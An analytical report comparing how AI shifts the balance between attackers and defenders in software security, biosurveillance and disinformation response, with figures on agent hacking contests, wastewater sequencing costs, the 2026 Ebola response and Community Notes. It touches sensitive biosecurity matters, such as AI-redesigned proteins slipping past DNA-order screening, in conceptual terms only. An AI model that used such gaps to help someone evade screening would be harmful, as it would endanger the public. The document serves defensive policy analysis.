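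Easy checking also helps developers train the AI, because they can let a model attempt a task many times and reward the attempts that succeed. This is easiest when a computer can do the scoring. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results can be verified. The evaluation tested AI research, not hacking, so it supports only the general idea that skills improve quickly where success is easy to check.

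Old patches are more direct evidence. While working through CyberGym, the agents found 18 incomplete past patches. Programmers had presumably believed these repairs worked, and no test had shown otherwise.

However, an exploit is a test for the defender too. A programmer can run it before the patch to confirm that the flaw is real, and afterward to confirm that the exploit no longer works, so both sides can check a discovered flaw about equally easily. It is harder to confirm that no variation of the exploit still works and that the patch hasn't broken something else, though parts of this can be tested easily. In the matches between agents, much of the defenders' apparent success vanished because they had disrupted a service, and an agent that tested every service after each change could avoid some of those failures. For some kinds of flaw, a programmer can also have a computer check a proof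 that the program contains none, though somebody must first state exactly what the program is supposed to do.

An attacker can test without risking detection only while he works on his own copy of the software. On a live network, each failed attempt may give him away. If the chance of detection is 5 percent per attempt, he has a 13 percent chance of making 40 attempts unnoticed. The argument is therefore strongest for widely sold software, which an attacker can buy and study in private, and weaker for a bank's internal systems, which he can't.

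In biology, slow and unclear feedback works against the attacker. A novice may work for days before finding out that the AI's advice was wrong, and even then may not know which part. This could be one reason AI had a much clearer effect on software attacks than on laboratory work in 2025. Fraud falls in between. A scammer knows a scam works when somebody pays, but every test uses up a potential victim and may lead to a complaint.

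### One attacker, one defender

None of these tests had one attacker facing many defenders, the feature that defines the asymmetry. The matches between agents had one attacker for each computer, and the laboratory trial had no defender. Its participants had to make something work, but no DNA company refused their orders and no health agency was watching for an outbreak. A study in which one person reads one message leaves out the platforms and newsrooms that would have to respond.

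The contest results look different when the attacker has a choice of victims. An agent that gets into 28.3 percent of computers would get into at least one of ten about 96 percent of the time, if its chances against each were independent. If better AI defenders halved its success rate on every computer, it would still get into at least one of the ten 78 percent of the time. Someone testing one computer at a time would correctly find that AI had cut break-ins by half, but would miss that the attacker's chance of getting into at least one computer had fallen much less.

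The tests also leave out the sharing among defenders that Lohn counts in favor of defense. Both teams in a match had identical computers, so a patch that worked for one should have worked for the other. In 16 of the 23 matches (70 percent), at least one team patched something. Finding a patch is a best-shot problem, so two defenders who pooled their results would have done better than the 54 percent that each managed alone. But at least one attacker got in somewhere in 9 of the 23 matches (39 percent), also higher than the rate for a single computer. Having more defenders makes it more likely both that someone finds a patch and that someone is breached before receiving it.

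Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly a patch spreads from the defender who has it to all the others, and in these matches patches never spread. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their contests excluded the long delays of real organizations. They propose adding some, for example by making each patch pass through several stages before anyone can install it. To test the asymmetry, an experimenter would also have to put the computers under separate owners, some busy or short of money, and count how many computers were still vulnerable when the attacker arrived.

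## Field records: biosurveillance

Unlike the tests of AI, real outbreaks involve many separate defenders who each have to act, some of them poor or overworked. These outbreaks provide much less evidence about attackers, because very few people have tried to spread disease on purpose.

### A cult and an insider

Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money than a lone attacker. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled about two dozen properties there and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. About a dozen members of the leader's inner circle carried out the crimes. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were helping to make. In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo. These attempts appear to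 have harmed nobody, and the cult turned to chemical weapons instead.

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to three media offices and two US senators. CIDRAP's news report *NRC* (2011) counts 22 infections and five deaths. The US Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist, had acted alone. Between 25 and 30 investigators had worked on the case full-time, interviewing more than 10,000 witnesses. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges, so no court weighed the evidence against him. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

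If the Justice Department is right, a single insider succeeded where a rich organization failed, which suggests that skill and access matter more than the number of people involved. The head of Aum's program had studied virology but, according to Bleek, lacked practical know-how, the kind of skill the laboratory trial with novices tried to measure.

Two cases are too few to show how often such attacks succeed, since one success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Other attacks may also have failed unnoticed. The authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks. When neighbors complained about a foul smell from a later one, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack.

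Bleek blames Aum's failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. The most detailed study of the cult, from the Washington research center CNAS (2011), led the columnist David Ignatius to compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

Neither case tested the defenses against a contagious disease, and both long predate today's AI. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and are not evidence that anyone had used a model in this way.

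### From first infection to protection

After a contagious disease starts to spread, protection depends on a chain of steps, and different people control each one.

| Step | Who must act | Closest aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A clinic, airport or sewage plant | Best shot |
| Sequencing | A laboratory that has the sample | Best shot |
| Recognition | Someone who sees that the result is unusual | Best shot |
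| Reporting | A hospital, then its government | Best shot, if several parties know |
| Confirmation | A reference laboratory | Best shot |
| Decision and containment | Every affected government | Close to weakest link |
| Countermeasure | Vaccine developers | Best shot for the invention |
| Uptake | The whole population | Total effort |

All eight steps have to work, though the early ones look easy because one success anywhere can warn everyone. If each step had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 43 percent of the time.

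The delays also add up. Suppose infections double every three days and nobody has yet slowed them. An alarm nine days sooner comes three doublings sooner, so the number of infections at the alarm is

2^(−9/3) = 1/8

of what it would have been, for example 1,000 instead of 8,000. A health department that can trace the contacts of 2,000 patients could cope with the first number but not the second. If infections doubled only every ten days, the same nine days would cut the number by a little less than half. And if a ministry then waits nine days before acting on the alarm, the whole gain is gone.

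### How soon airports could raise the alarm

Aircraft wastewater is a convenient place to look for new diseases because a few large airports receive passengers from most of the world. St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, simulated outbreaks of a respiratory disease in more than 3,200 places. In their main simulation, 20 busy airports tested wastewater from about half of all arriving international flights and detected 16 percent of the infected passengers. The airports took an average of 14.2 days to detect an outbreak that began in Geneva and 66.5 days to detect one that began in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

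Surveillance at twenty airports detected outbreaks only about 20 percent later than surveillance at thousands would have, and doubling the number to forty improved detection time by less than 10 percent. Detection therefore behaves much like a best shot, as long as the airports are well chosen.

However, countries would not benefit equally. Wherever an outbreak began, a few dozen infected people had typically carried the disease abroad by the time it was first detected. But the longer detection took, the larger the outbreak had grown in its country of origin. Such a network would therefore warn Japan of an outbreak in Kalemie at about the same stage of international spread as one in Geneva, but the Congolese would by then have a much bigger epidemic than the Swiss would. St-Onge and colleagues note that local doctors would probably notice a large outbreak before the airport network detected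 it.

Testing more flights gains less time than one might expect. If the airports detect half as many of the infected passengers, the alarm comes only about one doubling time later, because by then twice as many infected people are flying. The speed of the disease matters more. If T is the average number of days to first detection and T₂ is the number of days in which infections double, then for outbreaks that start in the same place

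T/T₂ + log₂T₂ = constant

For example, if airports take 45 days to detect a disease whose infections double every 3 days, they would take 84 days to detect one whose infections double every 6 days. They would detect the faster disease after 15 doublings and the slower one after 14. The faster disease leaves much less time to prepare, but would have infected only about twice as many people when detected.

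St-Onge and colleagues also simulated the spread of Alpha, a variant of the COVID-19 virus that the British government reported on December 14, 2020. In the median run, the airports detected it on October 29, 46 days before that report. Even when they detected only 4 percent of infected passengers, the median detection date was November 13.

This comparison makes airport surveillance look more useful than it is, because a laboratory can find a variant without recognizing that it is dangerous. British laboratories had sequenced samples of Alpha from September, but scientists did not realize until December that it was spreading unusually fast. An airport that found the same sequence in October might not have raised an alarm either. The simulation also began with a virus for which laboratories already had a test.

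A US program that tested volunteers arriving at four airports detected two forms of the Omicron variant before anyone else in the country reported them, BA.2 by about one week and BA.3 by about six weeks (Wegrzyn et al., 2023). For England and Wales, *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* compares testing aircraft wastewater with testing samples from intensive care patients, and finds that testing aircraft could lead to earlier first detection. A passenger can carry a virus through an airport well before anyone is ill enough for intensive care.

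### What it costs to find an unknown virus

Most wastewater tests detect only a particular virus, so they would miss an unexpected one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the water. It can find almost anything in principle, but most of what it reads is irrelevant. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which less than 0.6 percent of the sequences came from viruses, even after the researchers removed solids and bacterial cells.

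In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sewage data from several studies with local infection rates. They then estimated how much one site would need to spend each year to detect a virus before it had infected a given share of the population. The table shows their estimates for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19.

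| Method and source of data | Detection at 1% infected | Detection at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| All genetic material, San Francisco area | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| All genetic material, Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| All genetic material, Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| Listed viruses, San Francisco area | $69,100 | $69,100 |
| Listed viruses, Southern California | $101,000 | $287,000 |

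In a city of a million people, 1 percent is 10,000 infections and 0.01 percent is 100. If infections double every three days, the more sensitive system would raise the alarm 20 days sooner. Those 20 days would cost about $1.8 million a year on the San Francisco figures, and more than any city could afford on the Ohio figures. Grimm and colleagues attribute such differences to the sewers themselves and to how each laboratory prepared its samples, so better methods might greatly reduce the cost. Viruses that spread through feces are easier to find. For one like norovirus, a common stomach bug, detection at 1 percent costs between $52,200 and $141,000 a year.

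The cheaper method in the last two rows first concentrates the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses. It is good value if the next threat is one of them, but otherwise it may be worse than ordinary sequencing. Someone designing a new virus has no reason to choose one that the method targets.

Some of these networks now exist or are being developed. The European Commission has identified more than 20 candidate sites for wastewater monitoring, many of them at transport hubs. That is about as many as St-Onge and colleagues found sufficient worldwide. SecureBio's detection project, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, aims to find new pathogens before they spread widely, according to its *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*.

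Funding is a problem for biosurveillance in the United States. Resistbot's *Fully Fund CDC Wastewater Surveillance Program*, a petition to Congress, puts past funding for the national wastewater system at $125 million a year and says the Trump administration proposed cutting it to $25 million. At the San Francisco price, $125 million would pay for the more sensitive kind of sequencing at 63 sites, and $25 million for 12. The national system mostly tests for known diseases, which is cheaper. CBS News' *New disease threats follow Trump administration's health program cuts* describes deep cuts across federal health agencies, and Trust for America's Health titled a 2026 publication *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*. A monitoring network is easy to cut when there is no outbreak because it has few results to show until one begins.

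### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reports that the first infections probably came much earlier. By September 13 there were more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The outbreak was still going on at the end of October, when Kaleme's *Provincial Index Case of Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Disease in South Kivu Province* (2026) listed confirmed cases in seven provinces.

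Nobody released this virus on purpose, but the outbreak tested the whole chain of defense. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo for nearly two decades and had tests for it. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026) argues that gaps in the system for deploying those tests delayed recognition of the outbreak. Under the best-shot rule, one good laboratory can be enough, but it has to receive a sample from an early patient and run the right test. Nuzzo recommends tests that cover a whole family of viruses and more sequencing laboratories in each region, so that recognition depends less on correctly guessing what to look for.

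The response to the Bundibugyo outbreak was quick once people knew about it. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, count 12 days from the first report to the World Health Organization (WHO) to the declaration of an international emergency. The same process took 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. But the 12 days exclude the time the virus spread unnoticed before the first report. Discovering the outbreak two weeks sooner would have saved more time than cutting those 12 days to zero.

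A country can contain an outbreak even if its neighbor doesn't, so containment is not a pure weakest-link problem. Uganda confirmed cases of the same virus in May and had ended its outbreak by early September, according to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*. Nigeria was less well prepared. *Nigeria's Ebola scare exposes gaps in preparedness* reports that an imported case raised questions about the country's front-line services despite months of planning.

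Even a careful country is at risk while an epidemic continues next door. If it has a 95 percent chance of containing each imported case, 20 cases give it a 64 percent chance of at least one outbreak. Helping the Congo to control its epidemic may therefore protect Uganda more than further precautions in Uganda would. This is Varian's conclusion about helping the defender with the highest costs. Britain is spending £78 million on surveillance and front-line health services for the Ebola response, according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026).

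### Why a country or hospital might keep quiet

Reporting an outbreak can be expensive for the country that does it. On November 24, 2021, South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron. Britain announced a suspension of flights from southern Africa the next day. Many other countries imposed their own bans, including the United States, which restricted travel from eight countries in the region. Omicron had already reached Europe by then. The bans hurt South Africa even though its scientists had given the rest of the world the warning it needed.

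This can discourage the next report. Suppose a country finds a new virus. A report would bring it 40 in outside help and earlier control, cost it 100 in lost trade and tourism, and save other countries 1,000. The country would lose 60 by reporting, so it keeps quiet, although the world would gain 940. With compensation of slightly more than 60, the country would gain by reporting.

A good chance of exposure would also make reporting worthwhile. If foreign airports are 70 percent likely to find the virus within days, staying silent brings an expected loss of 70. Reporting then adds only 30 to that loss, which is less than the 40 it brings in return. Aircraft testing abroad could therefore encourage honest reporting at home. Based on the simulated detection times, this effect would be much stronger for Switzerland than for the Congo.

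Hospitals can face a similar choice when they suspect a case of a dangerous disease. Reporting it may mean a closed ward, staff in quarantine and frightened patients, and most suspicions turn out to be wrong. If one suspicious fever in 50 is the disease, a doctor who reports them all will usually cause this disruption needlessly. That makes it tempting to wait a day for another test, and the harm from waiting falls mostly on people outside the hospital. A quick, cheap confirmatory test would reduce the temptation, as would a rule that suspicion alone does not close a ward.

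The WHO's International Health Regulations legally require governments to assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if it may be an international emergency, to notify the WHO within the next 24. They also require countries to justify travel restrictions that go well beyond the WHO's advice. But the WHO cannot fine a government for failing to report or for imposing needless restrictions. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but did not give the WHO the power to impose fines. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

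The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to give countries that share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens access to some of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. But governments still have to agree on the details of this exchange before the agreement can open for signature. In September 2026 a British ambassador told a UN meeting that her country was committed to completing the negotiations, so a country that reported an outbreak then could not yet rely on the agreement for access. Even a finished agreement would not make up for the tourism a country loses when it reports an outbreak.

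### Vaccines in 100 days

CEPI's *Building Crisis-Ready Coalitions* (2026) defines the 100 Days Mission as the goal of making safe and effective vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The Ebola outbreak shows how far off that goal is. CEPI issued its first contracts within two weeks, and the Serum Institute of India took only 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of one candidate. Researchers first dosed volunteers 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic, when work on a vaccine had already begun.

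On day 100, however, there was still no approved vaccine. The first trials test mainly whether a vaccine is safe and provokes an immune response. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, wrote that CEPI needed another $128 million to keep the program on track and avoid delays to late-stage trials. They also pointed out that designing vaccines faster is not enough if factories, trials and regulators can't keep up.

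Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot problem because one that works can protect people everywhere, so it makes sense to try several at once. By late August, CEPI was funding five candidates, according to its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 67 percent. CEPI chose candidates that use different technologies, so they are less likely to all fail for the same reason.

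Hirshleifer's theory predicts neglect in such cases. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus in 2007. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026) argue in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* that there was no vaccine in 2026 because the world never invested in one. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that earlier outbreaks had been small, so a company could not expect many customers, and governments had other diseases to worry about.

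A few donors still provide much of the funding. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged $240 million for CEPI's 2027 to 2031 plan (CEPI, 2026), nearly all of it from Norway and Britain. That averages $48 million a year. The World Bank has proposed a "Day Zero" scheme that would let countries get money for vaccines and treatments at the first warning signs. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Brown University Pandemic Center, 2026) discusses how armed forces and health agencies could work together toward that goal. Defense ministries might be willing to pay for readiness that health budgets rarely cover.

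A finished vaccine still protects only if people take it. Suppose each infected person would infect two others in a population with no immunity, and the vaccine works perfectly. If 40 percent of people are vaccinated, each case leads to 1.2 new ones and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. At 60 percent, each case leads to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Every vaccination helps, and no single refusal ruins the result, so uptake is close to total effort. The match is inexact because refusals often cluster, so a town where few people are vaccinated can have an outbreak in a country where most people are.

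Lurie and Kelland judged that local surveillance, case reporting and contact tracing in the Congo were too weak to support an effective rollout of even a good vaccine. Vaccinators cannot easily protect the people around each case if they don't know where the cases are.

### Screening orders for DNA

All these steps come after somebody has fallen ill. DNA orders are a chokepoint, and screening them might prevent some attacks. The supplier can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

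Suppose each of 38 suppliers would catch a dangerous order 95 percent of the time. If the suppliers' mistakes were independent, an attacker who tried them all would have an 86 percent chance of getting an order past at least one. But if every refusal led to a police investigation, he would have to succeed on his first attempt, where his chance would be 5 percent. Sharing refusals therefore moves screening from close to a weakest link toward a best shot. Sharing would have made little difference in the test that Amodei cites, because nearly every supplier filled the order.

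AI can create gaps in screening that every supplier shares. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognized them. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Some of the software missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers to repair it. The repaired software caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

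Defense was at its quickest here because a handful of experts and companies fixed a problem for many suppliers at once. But suppliers still have to install the repair, and it doesn't help with suppliers that don't screen. Without making the proteins, nobody can tell how many of the remaining 3 percent would have been harmful.

At the end of 2025, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union required all suppliers to screen. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states had not yet approved it.

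Voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. They pay for software and staff, annoy honest customers with questions, and may lose orders to a competitor who asks none. A rule that researchers may spend public money only with suppliers that screen gives those suppliers more business, but an attacker who pays with his own money can ignore it. A law requiring screening would remove the competitor's advantage within one market, but it would not bind a supplier that sells only elsewhere.

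## Field records: disinformation response

A false story, like a disease, spreads from person to person, but it does no harm until people believe it or act on it. AI has made such stories very cheap to produce. There is less evidence that AI helps the people who make them find an audience, and even less that it helps them change anyone's mind.

### Many fakes, few readers

Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation also known as Operation Overload, publishes fake news videos under the logos of real broadcasters and newspapers. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, researchers counted 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024, or about 19 a month, and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, or about 73 a month. Most of the later items involved AI tools.

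On August 18, 2026, less than a month before Sweden's election, Matryoshka posted at least six videos attacking targets such as the governing parties and Ukrainian refugees. One imitated the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter and another the broadcaster Euronews. Nazari and Smirnova, in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, report that individual posts got between 133,000 and 211,000 views. They think that many of these views came from the operation's own accounts, which typically promote one item and then go quiet, and that few real people engaged. Odessa Journal reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, similarly found that Matryoshka's Bluesky posts averaged less than one like each and that some of its TikTok videos had ten times as many likes as views.

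Nobody has publicly identified the people who run Matryoshka, so it is not evidence that one person could do the same. A campaign that OpenAI stopped in August 2026 is not evidence of this either, because it involved at least two operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of other people's work, which is an easy way to fill a website even without AI. Most of the posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

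AI-made content can also find a huge audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels with artificial presenters and close to two million subscribers. The channels only occasionally mixed invented events into their political commentary, so most of the nearly two billion views may not have been of falsehoods. Their success may be due more to offering war news that people wanted to watch than to using AI, since Matryoshka used AI too.

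Even genuine views of a post don't show that it changed anyone's mind. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and found no meaningful relationship between seeing posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. The survey was too small to rule out a slight effect, and people, not AI, wrote the posts. Persuasion trials can't settle the question because their participants agree to read the message.

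### Six days in August

Most of the delay in removing the Swedish videos came before the formal report to X. A group of researchers and Sweden's public broadcaster reported on the videos within a day. On the evening of August 22, Nazari and Smirnova's organizations reported them to X as illegal impersonation. A day later, X refused to remove them, saying they did not qualify under the legal grounds of "scams and fraud". It took them down on August 24, six days after they appeared and less than two days after the formal report. X could have acted sooner without a report, since the operation's habits are well known and visible in X's own data.

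Bluesky is a much smaller company than X, but it now generally removes Matryoshka's posts before many people see them. Its success shows that a platform can do this on its own, but Bluesky's removals don't protect anyone on X. In earlier German cases, X restricted some of the accounts that spread the videos but often left up the accounts that first posted them.

Checking each fake can help the attacker. Matryoshka sends its videos to journalists and fact-checkers, including the Danish organization TjekDet, apparently to use up their time and get publicity from their replies. Nazari and Smirnova therefore advised Swedish groups not to check the videos one by one. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* likewise urges journalists to describe the whole campaign instead of reporting on isolated fakes.

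Removing a video also does not help people who have already watched it. When a correction appears on a Facebook post, Meta notifies those who reposted it, commented on it or asked for a correction, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta does not notify people who only watched.

### Corrections that need agreement

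X's Community Notes program asks volunteers to write short corrections, with sources, and other volunteers to rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its main algorithm predicts the rating that person u will give note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

where μ is a general average, iᵤ is the rater's usual generosity, and fᵤfₙ is high when the rater and the note share a point of view. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness, which must reach 0.40. If only one political camp likes a note, the algorithm mostly puts that down to shared views, and iₙ stays low. Ratings within a camp add up, much as under total effort. Between the camps the rule is closer to weakest link, since enthusiasm on one side can't make up for rejection on the other.

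The algorithm is also cautious about notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that when k people have rated a note, their ratings must exceed what the other terms predict by an average of at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. With 50 ratings the required margin is 0.47, but with 10 it is 0.76. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other test in a reconstruction of the algorithm. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many will never get more, because raters move on to newer posts.

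The delay in correcting a falsehood comes after people notice it. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99 percent of the misleading posts it studied had a correcting reply before anyone wrote a Community Note. For notes on health, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours from post to note, and about as long again from note to verdict.

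Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, studied 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5 percent reached agreement on publication. The notes that X published appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, though a few very late notes pull this average up. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found an average of 61.4 hours but a median of 18.1. Posts that received a note had typically collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about 6 hours.

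### How much a note slows a falsehood

Notes work well once they appear. Chuai and colleagues compared posts that had a published note with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that notes cut later reposts by 62 percent. People were also more likely to delete their posts if the posts had notes. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each noted post from 2023 with a combination of several other posts that had spread in the same way before the note appeared. They found 46.1 percent fewer reposts after the note, but only 11.6 percent fewer over the post's whole life, evidently because about three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared.

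We can roughly estimate the effect of the delay by assuming that reposting halves every 6.25 hours and that a note, once it appears, prevents 62 percent of the reposts still to come.

| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Reposts prevented, out of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 72% | 44% |
| 7 hours | 46% | 29% |
| 18 hours | 14% | 8% |
| 65 hours | under 0.1% | almost none |

These figures cover only posts that received a note. Of the 40,078 posts in Slaughter and colleagues' data for which somebody proposed a note, 16.9 percent received one, though some of the others may have been accurate and needed no note. If all the posts had spread equally widely, notes would have cut total reposts by only about 2 percent. This small overall effect is consistent with an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023). After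 the program expanded worldwide, engagement with misleading posts fell, but engagement with posts that volunteers had judged not misleading fell in parallel, so the drop can't be credited to the notes.

Notes don't seem to change how the people they correct behave later, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 posts that received a published note with a similar number whose notes never appeared. The corrected authors did not later post misleading content detectably less often than the others.

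### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. Human volunteers still rate the notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) compared 31,464 AI-written notes with 392,451 human-written ones from the program's first seven months.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share judged helpful, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
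| Median time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 |

AI writers can choose easier posts, which could explain part of their lead. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. X published a smaller share of the AI's notes, 13 percent compared with 18 percent of the human ones, but it showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings.

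AI has since become much faster at proposing notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI note writer built by X's Community Notes team. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it was first 60 percent of the time. In June 2026 it wrote 52 percent of published notes while using only 22 percent of all ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. Daily published notes rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived, though other changes at X may have contributed.

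AI has therefore helped with the scarcest resource, raters' time, but it can't make raters agree sooner. If AI wrote every health note instantly, the raters' verdict would still take six or seven hours, and about half of the reposts would have happened by then. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as good as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published over about ten months. But notes that both methods publish would have appeared only 0.9 hours sooner at the median.

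Because the new rule requires less agreement, it would also make notes harder to block but easier for coordinated accounts to get published. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could block 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted under the current system, but only 5.6 percent under the new rule. Five accounts working together could get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes published under the new rule, up from 4.0 percent.

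A few AI programs now do work that the system was meant to divide among many people. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight of them wrote half of all visible notes in early May 2026. If these programs miss the same kinds of misleading posts, volunteers may have to catch them, and there could be fewer volunteers in future. An earlier Indicator article describes research that found that note requests, notes and ratings fell after X introduced Grok, a chatbot that users can ask whether a post is true. The timing does not prove that Grok caused the decline. Human writers produced about as many notes in early 2026 as in late 2025, so AI writers had not yet displaced them.

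### Fact-checkers cut and kept

Professional fact-checking needs less agreement. On Facebook, a rating from one approved organization could be enough for Meta to label a post and show it to fewer people, while a Community Note doesn't affect how widely Meta distributes it. But professionals are slow as well. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

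In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and introduce Community Notes modeled on X's. It renewed contracts with fact-checkers elsewhere for 2026, reportedly for less money. In September 2026, it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. The Oversight Board asked Meta to keep the fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

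Meta says its American Community Notes program has more than 1.4 million contributors and has produced over 50,000 notes in a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is 0.036 notes per contributor. The program averages about 90 notes a day, compared with roughly 300 on X worldwide. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3 percent of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. One website is a narrow sample, but so few of its debunked posts had notes that notes can hardly have replaced fact-checks on them.

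Cutting fact-checkers may also weaken community notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of notes on X refer to a fact-checking source. EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checkers, wants Meta to use notes alongside professional checks. Its members would benefit from this, but the Oversight Board also found that notes depend on reliable outside sources.

### Governments and platforms

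The United States has closed several offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 when its legal authority expired, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department's office of censoring Americans. Its defenders said it had exposed foreign operations abroad. Volunteers and journalists noticed the Swedish videos within a day without help from these offices, but they lack government intelligence about who is behind a campaign.

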